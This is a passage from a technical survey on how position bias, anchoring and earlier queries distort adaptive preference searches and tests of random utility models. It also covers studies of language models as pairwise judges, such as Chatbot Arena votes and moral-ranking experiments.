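As a search closes in on a good region, the options in each pair usually become more similar, so a fixed position bias distorts the estimated trade-offs more. Suppose the option with more memory always comes first and γ is 0.5. For 16 extra gigabytes at $300, the bias raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.9, and a program that doesn't account for position estimates that a gigabyte is worth about $33 to her. For 4 extra gigabytes at $75, the bias raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.6, and the estimate is about $56. Her true value is $25 per gigabyte in both cases.

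Background contrast is different because its effect on the logit shrinks in proportion to the difference in memory. After $40 pairs, the program would infer $32.50 a gigabyte from either pair, so the error doesn't grow as the options become more similar.

When options are similar, more of them can also act as decoys. An option that loses to the incumbent late in the search is often a slightly worse version of it, as w is of x. If remembering w makes x more attractive, the incumbent has another advantage in the next pair. This is speculative, since Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no such effect with lotteries and most decoy experiments keep the decoy visible.

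### An illustration of path dependence

The following example search uses invented numbers. It includes computers x, y and z, plus a basic model with 8 gigabytes for $750. Across all four, each extra gigabyte costs $18.75. The buyer values each extra gigabyte at $25, so z is the best computer for her. Background contrast follows the averaging formula with k at 0.5, and the background is the average trade-off in all earlier pairs.

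The program begins with a practice pair in which extra memory costs either $40 or $10 a gigabyte. Whichever option she picks, it next shows her x and y. If she picks x, she then chooses between x and z, and if she picks y, she chooses between y and the basic model. The program recommends whichever option she picks last.

After the $40 pair, the buyer values a gigabyte at $32.50 and picks x over y 71% of the time. That value then falls to $27.19 because she has seen a cheaper trade-off, and she picks z over x 75% of the time. If she gives the more likely answer each time, the program recommends z.

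After the $10 pair, she values a gigabyte at $17.50, just below its price, and picks x only 48% of the time. If she picks y, the program shows her the basic model next. Her rate has recovered to $19.69 by then, so she narrowly favours y, and the program recommends it. Yet at her own rate she would choose z over y 77% of the time.

| Practice pair | Picks x over y | Program recommends z | Recommends x | Recommends y | Recommends basic model |
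|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 a gigabyte | 71% | 53% | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| No context effect | 60% | 41% | 19% | 22% | 18% |
| $10 a gigabyte | 48% | 25% | 23% | 26% | 26% |

A fixed list of questions would not have prevented the context effect. If the last question had always been y against z, she would have picked z 83% of the time after the $40 pair and 54% after the $10 pair, a slightly larger difference than the one in the table. But in the adaptive search, a buyer who picks y never sees z, so her answers contain no direct evidence that the program has missed a better computer.

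### Evidence from follow-up prices

The simplest adaptive sequence has two questions, and economists have studied it for decades. A survey asks people whether they would pay a given price for a public good, such as cleaner air, then asks about a higher price if they said yes or a lower one if they said no. In *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, Herriges and Shogren note that the first and second answers imply significantly different distributions of what people would pay. They propose anchoring on the first price as one explanation.

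Suppose cleaner air is worth $50 to someone, and her valuation moves 30% of the way towards the first price she hears. If the survey starts at $40, her valuation falls to $47, so she accepts $40 and then rejects $48. If it starts at $60, her valuation rises to $53, so she rejects $60 and then accepts $52. Her answers imply a valuation below $48 in the first case and above $52 in the second.

The selection rule strengthens the effect of anchoring. After a yes, anchoring lowers the respondent's valuation just as the program raises the price, and after a no, it raises her valuation just as the program lowers the price. Anchoring therefore always pushes the second answer toward the opposite of the first. If the second price had been fixed at $30, the respondent who had accepted $40 would have said yes with or without anchoring.

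*Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, by Bateman, Day and colleagues, describes another possible cause besides anchoring, in which people who accept the first price feel they have made a deal and see a higher price as a loss. This would lower acceptance only after a yes. People may also answer strategically, since a second price suggests that the first was not the real cost.

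Bateman and his colleagues tested a format intended to remove the surprise of a follow-up question. It tells people at the start that the cost lies between a low and a high figure, asks about one of them, and asks about the other only if the first answer leaves it open. Even with this warning, people's acceptance of a given price depended on how the survey presented it, and the researchers concluded that the format encourages strategic answers.

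The size of the resulting error varies. *A general model of starting point bias* (Chien, Huang and Shaw, 2005) found strong anchoring in a survey about air quality in three Taiwanese cities, and reports that ignoring response biases would seriously understate what people would pay. In simulations, *Implications of Bid Design and Willingness-To-Pay Distribution for Starting Point Bias* (Veronesi, 2011) found that a balanced, symmetric set of prices may leave only a very modest bias even when anchoring is very strong. In the example above, starting half the people at $40 and half at $60 would produce errors in opposite directions. These can offset each other in a survey average, but not in a search for one person's best option, which uses only that person's answers.

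Flachaire and Hollard, in *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys*, report that in earlier studies the gain in precision from the second question disappeared once the analysis controlled for these effects. They propose a model intended to preserve that gain.

### What people do in longer sessions

People in an adaptive session can also change their answers to influence what they see next. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, recorded comments from chemical engineering postgraduates who, in each of 32 rounds, picked one of several designs for a program to test. One participant knowingly picked a poor design, explaining, "I'll select it to stop it getting recommended." Another picked a design to see more of the same type, and also asked for a way to say that a design should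 not appear again.

The first participant's tactic made sense because the program tested only the chosen design, so a design that nobody picked could keep coming back. The participants were choosing experiments rather than reporting which design they liked, so their answers were not dishonest. But a preference search would treat the same choice as evidence that the participant liked the design, and would look for similar designs. Adaptive selection creates this problem, because answers can't change which designs appear in a fixed list. The comments come from a handful of people, and Savage and del Rio Chanona didn't count how often anyone answered this way.

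A person's goals may also change during a session. In a paper written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou and colleagues say this is a challenge for preferential Bayesian optimization, which assumes one fixed utility function. They argue that pairwise answers are particularly vulnerable to changing criteria when the program chooses a poor option to link one query to the next. In their experiment, 360 participants guided a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Each participant used one of six interfaces, including ratings, pairwise choices and rankings.

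The results don't show how often people changed their goals. Ou and colleagues measured decision times, the number of rounds, satisfaction and the program's estimate of utility, but they didn't repeat pairs to see whether the answers changed. A rise in estimated utility is weak evidence of stable goals, since the program selects options to increase it. But people who made pairwise choices finished in fewer rounds than people who rated one option at a time, which gave their goals less time to change.

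### Queries that people can answer easily

Some methods avoid pairs that are too close, though for reasons unrelated to context. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or too different to compare. Their answer model accounts for both, so the program favours pairs a moderate distance apart. Erarslan and colleagues assume that people can't tell two options apart when the utility gap is below a threshold, and let them answer that neither is better. Their program tends to choose pairs with a gap near that threshold, since a much smaller gap would probably produce a tie and a much larger one an obvious answer.

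Three operators of a food extruder tried the method. Each ran 30 rounds, the first 15 with settings fixed in advance, and declared two to four ties. All three were satisfied with the final product, and none found settings they liked better in one to four further attempts. This shows that people can work with such a program, but the trial had no comparison group and did not test for order effects.

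Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that the best next question for a person must take account of mental limits as well as information. In their method, a person adjusts an option along a line instead of choosing between two options. They suggest that a program could learn to avoid regions where someone answers inconsistently, but leave this to future work.

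Moderately spaced pairs give only limited protection against context. Raising the utility gap from 0 to 1 reduces the effect of a 0.5 push towards the better option from 12 points to 9, and a comparison then provides 79% of the maximum information. A gap of 2 reduces the effect to 4 points, but the information falls to 42%. Two options can also be easy to tell apart but have a small utility gap, as when one computer has far more memory but costs much more.

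### Adaptive and random queries for the same people

A yoked sequence would test whether adaptive selection strengthens context effects. The program would choose pairs based on one buyer's answers, and a second buyer would receive the same pairs in the same order, regardless of her own answers. A third would receive those pairs in random order. All three would then answer the same test pairs. Differences between the second and third buyers, averaged over many such groups, would show the effect of the order, and differences between the first and second would show the effect of fitting the sequence to a person's own answers.

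No published experiment of this kind appears to exist for preference queries. The closest is *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023), in which 193 online workers compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each worker answered one block of adaptive queries and one of random queries, with questions in between to clear their memory. The researchers randomised the order of the blocks and the position of the options. Each worker then chose between the policies recommended from the two blocks. The adaptive method outperformed random queries by 21%.

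This suggests that adaptive selection was worthwhile overall, but it doesn't measure context effects. Adaptive queries could have distorted some answers and still produced better recommendations because they were more informative. The data might show whether people answer random queries differently after an adaptive block, although the questions in between would weaken any carry-over. Johnston and colleagues took their design from an earlier study of 2,255 wine consumers, which also tested two methods on each person.

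*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports two robotics experiments with a similar structure, which compared types of feedback and speeds of learning. Participants answered ten queries from each of several algorithms, including random and information-based selection, in randomised order. The experiments had 18 and 14 participants, so they would have had little power to detect a modest context effect.

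Language models would make better yoked partners than people. Two copies of the same model start with the same preferences, so the same pairs are close for both.

### The case for adaptive selection

Adaptive selection may reduce some context effects by shortening the session. In Brochu and colleagues' image search, the best adaptive rule cut the number of clicks from about 18 to 9. If fatigue or changing tastes shifted choices by 0.02 logits per query, the total shift by the last query would be 0.18 logits instead of 0.36. An adaptive search could therefore produce more consistent answers even if context had a stronger effect on each choice between close options.

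Adaptive selection can strengthen context effects only where they exist. In Wilcox's experiment with lotteries, the previous choice had little if any effect on the next. A search among such options could use very close pairs with little risk that earlier choices would affect later ones.

Shorter sessions help most with effects that build up gradually. They help much less with background contrast, which Simonson and Tversky found after a single earlier pair, or with position bias present from the first query. If γ is 0.5 and the incumbent always comes first, halving the number of queries would not change the incumbent's advantage in each comparison.

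## Testing whether any latent utility fits the answers

Every context effect departs from the standard model, but a latent utility may still have produced the answers, because looser models also use utilities. The claim that "no latent utility fits" therefore means little without a list of the models it rules out.

### Four models and their conditions

P(ab) is the probability that a judge chooses a over b. The table lists four models from strictest to loosest. Each example fits the model in its row but none of the models above it.

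| Model | Condition on the rates | Example: P(ab), P(bc), P(ac) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ordering without noise | Every rate is 0% or 100%, with no cycles | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| One utility with independent, identically distributed noise | Strong stochastic transitivity | 69%, 60%, 77% |
| Any random utility model | P(ab) + P(bc) + P(ca) is at most 2 for every triple | 67%, 67%, 33% |
| A utility that may change with history | None, unless the model restricts the changes | 100%, 100%, 0% |

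The second row gives the buyer's rates for computers z, x and y. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then the rate at which a beats c is at least the larger of those two rates. It holds in the second model because the rate depends only on the utility gap, and the gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c.

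A random utility model also lets tastes vary from query to query and lets the noise on different options be correlated. For pairwise choices, this is equivalent to a mixture of orderings, in which the judge draws a complete ranking at random at each query and follows it. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) traces this result to Block and Marschak in 1960. No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so at most two of these can be true in any draw, and the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. No ranking can reverse all three either, so the probabilities add up to at least 1.

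With up to five options, rates that satisfy this condition for every triple always fit some random utility model. With more options, the rates must also meet other conditions. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example with seven options in which the higher-ranked option wins barely more than half the time against near neighbours in the ranking and almost always against distant options. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, yet no mixture of orderings produces them. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone will find a manageable list of conditions for every number of options. With seven options, a computer can still check directly whether any mixture of the 5,040 orderings produces a given set of rates.

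Many experiments use another condition, weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that a beat c at least half the time when a beats b and b beats c at least half the time. Neither this condition nor the one for random utility implies the other. The third example in the table violates weak stochastic transitivity. In another of Si's examples, a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time, and a beats c 60% of the time. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but give a sum of 2.2. A judge with a clear ranking could produce them if she found a and c unusually hard to compare. A sum above 2 therefore rules out random utility models, but not every model that includes a utility.

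### A judge with three states

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who lets his advisor choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching, so she ranks the alumni centre (a), the library (b) and the coffee shop (c) in the order a-b-c on Mondays, b-c-a on Wednesdays and c-a-b on Fridays. Overall, she picks a over b two thirds of the time, b over c two thirds of the time, and c over a two thirds of the time. This pattern looks irrational even though she follows a consistent ordering each day. The three proportions sum to exactly 2, which a random utility model allows.

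If the student offers a or b only on Mondays, b or c only on Wednesdays, and c or a only on Fridays, and the advisor always picks the first-named place, the sum is 3. No random utility model can produce this sum, even though she ranks the places consistently within each day.

In a preference search, earlier queries could take the place of the timetable by putting a judge in one of three states with these orderings. If the three states are equally likely before every pair, each rate is two thirds and the sum is 2. If the selection rule selects a and b only in the first state, b and c only in the second, and c and a only in the third, the sum is 3. If the rule matches pairs to states for a fraction w of its queries and selects the rest regardless of state, the sum is 2 + w.

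The example starts at the limit, so any matching breaks it. With three equally good options, history has to shift each choice by more than 0.69 logits to raise every rate above two thirds, and real context effects are weaker. In Wilcox's experiment, the previous choice shifted lottery choices by at most about 0.12 logits. In Simonson and Tversky's studies, opposite backgrounds shifted choices by about 1.3 logits on average, or 0.65 in each direction if the two backgrounds had equal effects.

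With unequal options, two states are enough to exceed the limit. One example is the buyer whose value for a gigabyte rises from $25 to $32.50 after pairs with expensive memory and falls to $17.50 after pairs with cheap memory. If the program asks about x and y, and about z and x, only after pairs with expensive memory, she picks x over y 71% of the time and z over x 85% of the time. If it asks about y and z only after pairs with cheap memory, she picks y 56% of the time. The sum is 2.12. It would be 1.52 without any context effect, and 1.56 if each background came before every pair half the time. An ordinary selection rule doesn't look for such cycles, so a real search would match pairs to histories this way only by accident.

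Selection can't create the violation on its own. If one judge draws a fresh ranking at every query, and history doesn't affect the draw, then the same mixture of rankings applies to every pair, however the program chose it. But history can also carry information about a state that it did not cause. Suppose that each of the three orderings is held by a third of buyers, who never change their minds. A program could infer each buyer's ordering from questions about other options, then ask only the first group about a and b, only the second about b and c, and only the third about c and a. The pooled rates would again add up to 3. A model that gave each buyer her own utility and used all the answers would fit perfectly, as the factorization of the likelihood implies.

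Stopping rules can also mislead a tester by inflating the observed share of the option that ends the questioning. If each true rate is two thirds and the program repeats each pair until the judge first picks the option favoured by the cycle, the observed shares sum to 2.43 on average, while the true rates sum to 2. The tester could then reject a correct random utility model.

The order of comparisons can also hide cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) studied random procedures for choosing between lotteries. They showed that someone who orders the remaining comparisons based on the result of the first can make cycles rarer, and can eliminate them for the simplest lotteries. A small number of cycles is therefore weak evidence of a fixed preference ordering.

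### Intransitive choices in people

The classic claim that people's preferences can form cycles comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Eight students chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles, in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles differed by only about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning, so a student might ignore the difference and take the bigger prize. The first and last gambles differed by about 17 points, so the same student might prefer the better chance. These choices would form a cycle even if earlier queries had no effect and the pairs were not selected adaptively.

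Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which people can violate by changing their minds even if they have a consistent ranking at every moment. His statistical test was also faulty, and Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the reported violations was significant under a correct test. Tversky had picked the eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data using the limit on sums. Six of the eight students exceeded the limit for at least one triple, but only one exceeded it by clearly more than chance would explain.

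They then ran the experiment again with 18 people they had not screened, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals. One person significantly violated the random utility conditions in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes. The test was reasonably powerful, since in simulations it rejected random utility for 77% of randomly chosen patterns that violated it.

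The researchers put the pairs in random order and separated them with filler questions, so any change in a person's preferences during the session would have affected all the pairs roughly equally. This makes the test fair, but it also means the result can't show what would happen if an adaptive program chose the pairs.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's claim was weak but objected to the new test. Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on 66 days out of 100, and has the reverse cycle on the other 34. Her preferences are intransitive every day, yet the sum is 1.98, so she passes the test. Birnbaum therefore recommended looking at whole patterns of answers. One participant's answers in the new experiment formed the same four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. If the answers were independent and came from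 transitive rankings, the chance of so many cycles would be at most 0.8%, although there were five sets of four gambles in which such a pattern could have appeared.

Birnbaum also found that for 15 of the 18 participants, answers agreed more between rounds close together than between rounds far apart. That suggests preferences changed gradually, whereas the test assumes that answers are independent and have constant probabilities. Birnbaum developed formal tests of this assumption in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (2012). In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues responded that these tests had unknown error rates, that the results didn't hold up in the two thirds of the data Birnbaum had not analysed, and that the data passed an established test of independence.

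Drift would be a bigger problem in an adaptive search than in this experiment, because the pairs in a search also change over time. If early queries compare very different computers and late ones compare similar ones, the buyer judges the two kinds of pair in different states.

Asking each question twice within a round separates errors from cycles, because a person who reverses her answer within minutes has probably made a mistake. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this method to estimate that only about 1% of 327 people were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles. However, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many individuals in six replications of Tversky's task violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. The two results are compatible, since a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cyclical preference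 at any moment.

Pooling data from different people can mislead in a similar way. In a snack experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. A single utility with independent noise would require the last figure to be at least 84%. But a population with different but consistent tastes could have produced all three figures, because the proportions choosing KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over fruit snacks, and fruit snacks over KitKat add up to 1.81, which is below the maximum of 2 for such a population. Both in this experiment and in one about the similarity of images, differences between people also explained the violations better than the difficulty of the comparisons did.

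### Seven language models on four tasks

In a study published in September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the second model in the table. They gave seven open-weight language models 50 items for each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The language models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders, so the study involved no adaptive selection.

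The researchers ranked the items by average win rate. For each triple a, b, c in that order, they measured how far P(ac) fell short of the larger of P(ab) and P(bc), and averaged the shortfalls. Even a judge with one utility would show some shortfall by chance, so they compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which only the difference in average win rates affected the answers. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task.

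The paper states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true only under the paper's own definition, which requires independent, identically distributed noise. The usual definition is broader, and the advisor with three classrooms fits a random utility model in that broader sense while violating even weak stochastic transitivity. The results therefore count against a single utility with independent noise but not against random utility in general. The mixture of orderings that the researchers propose instead is itself a random utility model.

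The test was repeated separately for each combination of wording and order to check whether either had caused the violations. The violations remained significant for every model and task. The median excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

These controls don't fully rule out a single utility combined with position bias, because the bias doesn't cancel when the order is fixed. Suppose items a, b and c always appear in that order, with utilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the position bias γ is 0.5. The judge picks a over b 52% of the time and b over c 67% of the time, but a over c only 57% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. The main analysis combined both orders, but it also combined four wordings, which may have shifted the utilities. A more direct test would keep one wording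 and average the two orders.

The labels are another possible cause of violations. According to the published procedure, the program drew two random letters for each pair of items and kept them through all the wordings and both orders. If a model tends to pick "A" over "Q", every answer about that pair shifts the same way. The shift would differ between pairs, which could create violations even in a model with one stable utility. The researchers did not run their test with the same letters for every pair.

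Under the proposed mixture model, a language model has up to five sets of utilities. For each answer, it draws one set at random, then either follows that set with logistic noise or picks one of the two options with equal probability. When fitted to some of the pairs and tested on the others, the mixture model predicted answers as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry utility in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car.

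Some of the fitted orderings are easy to interpret. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component (59% of the weight) favors children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) favors doctors and executives. DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments of city size seem to reflect confusion about particular facts. Two components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest component ranks it 41st.

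The mixture can't be the whole explanation, though. For eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture was effectively a single ordering, but the answers still significantly violated strong stochastic transitivity. For example, OLMo 3 7B's judgments of half-lives had an excess shortfall of about 8 percentage points. Letter preferences, position bias or unusually difficult pairs could explain such cases.

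### Moral choices and presentation order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested random utility models in the wider sense. Five language models judged which of two short descriptions was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The researchers made six sets of seven descriptions with different levels of severity, and presented every pair in both orders. They analysed the two orders separately, which gave 12 sets of rates for each model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model, so the rates contain no sampling error.

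Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, but only 13 fitted any random utility model. None of those 13 came from Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every pair had the same history, so neither carry-over nor adaptive selection can explain the failures.

Some of the failures may mean less than they appear to. Suppose a model picks a over b 99% of the time, b over c 99% of the time and a over c 95% of the time. Its answers almost always follow the ranking a, b, c, but the sum is 2.03, and without sampling error any excess over 2 counts as a violation. GPT-5.2 had a consistent majority ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, but only five fitted a random utility model.

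Position bias could also have caused some of the violations, because each set showed each pair in only one order. Suppose a is shown before b, b before c, and c before a. A judge who considers all three equally bad and has a position bias γ of 1 logit picks the first option 73% of the time, so the three probabilities sum to 2.19, which is above the limit of 2. If the order instead follows a single list, so that a is also shown before c, a constant bias can break the limit only if it exceeds about 2.1 logits. Some of the judges of summaries had biases about that large or larger. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

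When the researchers averaged each model's rates over the six levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models fitted a random utility model. Their rankings were also very similar, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of aggregation because no individual set from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok matched that model's average ranking.

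This criticism is fair for averages over different descriptions, but averaging over the two orders is easier to justify. If the answers reflect one utility and a constant position bias, the averages still rise with the utility gap, so they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and every sum is at most 2. The published averages combine severity and order, so they don't show how many failures would disappear if order alone were balanced.

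### Near-copies on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two replies from anonymous language models. Its leaderboard gives each language model a Bradley–Terry score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit for a over c is the logit for a over b plus the logit for b over c. Luce's choice axiom implies this rule as well as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a third option never changes the odds between two others.

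Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the rule on about 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They fitted

logit P(ab) = k × (score of a − score of b),

with k set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for models with a common origin. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

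Arena chooses which models to compare partly from earlier votes, but this doesn't undermine the result, because the selection terms drop out of the likelihood. The researchers also checked whether the effect came from the weeks just after a model's launch, when Arena may sample it differently. Leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64.

These votes can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that a scores 0.5 higher than its sibling b, and that b has the same score as an unrelated model c. With a k of 1.37, a beats b 66% of the time but beats c only 62% of the time. However, the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a sum to 1.54, well within the random-utility limit of 2.

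Correlated noise would explain the pattern. Two versions of a model share most of their quirks, so a voter's reaction to those quirks affects both replies equally and cancels out, which makes the remaining difference easier to see. The three multipliers correspond to noise correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20, assuming no correlation between unrelated models. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and the Arena data can't separate the two explanations.

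Arena shows only two replies at a time, so its votes can't be used to test whether a third option changes the odds between the first two. To test this, four language models judged replies to 200 prompts, in lists of two or three. Replacing an unrelated third reply with a near-copy of reply *a* raised the odds of the remaining reply over *a* by about 10% (0.10 logits, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16). The near-copy took more of its votes from *a*, as a random utility model with correlated noise would predict.

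Much of this shift may come from combining prompts, because related models tend to do well and badly on the same ones. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 logits and not clearly different from zero, although two of the four judges did show a shift.

The effect on the leaderboard is small because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. Correcting for whether models belong to the same family moved no model by more than three places. A preference search could be affected more, since its options usually grow more alike. If people judge near-copies more decisively, a program that assumes the same noise for every pair will overestimate the last few utility gaps.

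## Query designs and models that allow for context

A program can deal with context effects by arranging its queries so that the effects cancel out, or by including them in its model of the answers. The second approach also depends on how the queries are arranged, because a model can't estimate the effect of a context that never varies.

### Arranging the queries

Varying which option comes first requires no extra queries, and it lets the program estimate the position bias γ instead of attributing it to the incumbent. But choosing the order by coin toss can leave a short session unbalanced. In about one session in nine, an incumbent that appears in 20 queries comes first at least 14 times or at most six. If γ is 0.5, coming first 14 times gives it an average advantage of 0.2 logits. Shuffling positions within blocks of four queries, so that the incumbent comes first in two queries per block,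 prevents this imbalance.

Asking about each pair in both orders measures γ without assuming anything about the utility gap, but it doubles the number of queries. With people, it also introduces the history term c, because the buyer may remember her first answer.

Breaking up runs of similar pairs reduces c without measuring it. In the averaging formula for background contrast, c depends on the mean price per gigabyte in earlier pairs. If the program alternates between pairs in which memory costs $40 per gigabyte and pairs in which it costs $10, the mean stays near $25, the buyer's own rate, and c stays near zero. However, her answers are less informative. With 16 extra gigabytes at either price, her utility gap is 0.96, so each answer provides about 80% as much information as one about an evenly balanced pair. The program also has to guess her rate in advance. If it were really $20 and k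 were 0.5, she would still answer as if it were $22.50. Unrelated filler questions, which Regenwetter and colleagues put between their pairs, don't require this guess but take up the buyer's time.

Asking about the same pair twice, after different histories, measures the context effect c directly, because subtracting one logit from the other cancels the utility gap. Each measurement takes two queries, and the first answer becomes part of the second query's history. A buyer who remembers that answer may repeat it, which would hide the effect. Partly for this reason, Wilcox put 50 trials between the two queries.

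Randomly chosen queries don't remove either term, but they can help detect distortion. Because earlier answers don't determine which pairs they compare, a model that fits their answers poorly may have estimates distorted by context or selection. Random queries can also reach options that the search has abandoned. In the earlier example of path dependence, a buyer who picked y never saw the better computer z, and one random query could have compared the two. The drawback is again that random queries provide less information. At the start of the search among x, y and z, a random pair provides 0.12 bits on average, just over half as much as the best pair.

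Giving a language model a fresh context for each query sets c to zero and leaves γ unchanged, but the program has to resend its instructions every time. If the instructions take 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and each pair takes 100, then 60 fresh prompts contain 36,000 tokens, compared with 6,500 for one prompt that lists all 60 pairs. An adaptive search can't use the single prompt because it needs each answer before choosing the next pair. A bigger drawback of fresh contexts is that an answer from an empty conversation may not predict what the model would choose in the middle of a long task.

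### A budget of 60 queries

Suppose a buyer will answer 60 queries, and the program must also determine whether earlier pairs affect her choices. With a ten-point effect, she would pick x over an equally good computer 55% of the time after a pair with expensive memory and 45% of the time after a pair with cheap memory, so c would be +0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

The program could divide its queries as in the table. The random probes are 10 randomly chosen pairs. The program asks about each pair twice, once after an adaptive query with expensive memory and once after one with cheap memory. For half of the pairs, the expensive condition comes first.

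| Part of the budget | Queries | Purpose | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 30 | Find the best computer | – |
| Swapped repeats of adaptive pairs | 10 | Measure γ | 0.45 logits |
| Random probes | 20 | Measure the history effect | 22 points, or 0.9 logits |

If each answer is close to a coin toss, its variance is about 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two sets of 10 answers is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or 22 percentage points. The probes would detect a ten-point effect about 7% of the time, barely above the usual test's 5% false-alarm rate. Even Simonson and Tversky's average effect, about 31 points for an evenly balanced pair, would reach significance only about a third of the time. Turning all 60 queries into probes would cut the standard error to 13 points, still larger than the ten-point effect, and leave no queries for the search.

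The estimate of γ is more precise. The standard error in the table uses only the swapped pairs, but if the program balances positions throughout, all 60 answers contribute and the standard error falls to about 0.26. That is small enough to detect a bias as large as those in some language models, but not a γ of 0.2.

Measuring a ten-point history effect therefore requires many people. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 repeated pairs, or 39 buyers with 10 pairs each. The result is an average, so opposite effects could cancel out. With a language model, 780 fresh prompts would be enough, each containing one of the two histories. If the model outputs the probability of each answer, two prompts are enough for any one pair.

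### Position and history terms

The smallest change to the Bradley–Terry model adds one coefficient for position and one for history:

logit P(x chosen over y) = u(x) − u(y) + γs + δf(h).

Here f(h) is a number that summarises the history, such as +1 if x was chosen in the previous query, −1 if y was, and 0 otherwise. For background contrast, it can be the mean price per gigabyte in earlier pairs times the difference in memory between x and y. This works only if the mean changes during the session. If memory cost $40 per gigabyte in every earlier pair, the buyer would always answer as if a gigabyte were worth $32.50, and these answers would look the same as those from a stable utility.

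Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give an exact condition for estimating γ. When the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options, the answers identify γ if the values of s around at least one closed loop of comparisons don't add up to zero. The utilities cancel around such a loop, as in the earlier example with x, y and z. The smallest loop is a pair shown in both orders. The same argument applies to δ on its own, with f(h) in place of s.

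A search that discards losing options never forms a loop, so it can't estimate either coefficient unless it assumes that similar options have similar utilities, as a Gaussian process does. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that no search can identify a bias attached to an option itself from comparisons alone, and that a "correction" for such a bias only reproduces the analyst's prior assumption.

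In simulations with ten options and four judges, Cai and colleagues' estimates of γ had a typical error of 0.37 logits with 400 judgments and 0.11 with 12,800, even though the simulated answers contained extra noise that the model left out. The best option is still the one with the highest utility, but with background contrast the program must assume a particular background, because the best computer at the buyer's own rate may not be the one she would choose at a given shop's prices.

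### Correcting model judges with human answers

DIAL applies the position term to language models that judge chatbots' replies. It gives each judge its own γ and its own utility for every chatbot, instead of averaging judgments over both orders of the replies. It then extracts the scores that the judges share. Human answers are scarce, so the simplest version assumes that human utilities are a multiple of these scores and uses the human answers only to estimate the multiplier.

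A second version also lets the human answers change the shared scores. It minimises

human loss + λ × judge loss,

where each loss measures how badly the fitted utilities predict that group's answers. A large λ relies on the judges to determine the scores, and a λ of zero ignores them. The program picks the λ that should best predict a human answer left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human votes. The largest set, from Chatbot Arena, covers 20 chatbots and has 5,430 votes with a clear winner. The judges' position biases differed in direction as well as size. In one test, the researchers took the five most order-sensitive judges and discarded 95% of the swapped copies. A pooled model without γ then predicted human votes much worse, while the models with γ remained stable. The models with γ also remained stable when the researchers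 added eight artificial judges that picked the first reply 90% of the time.

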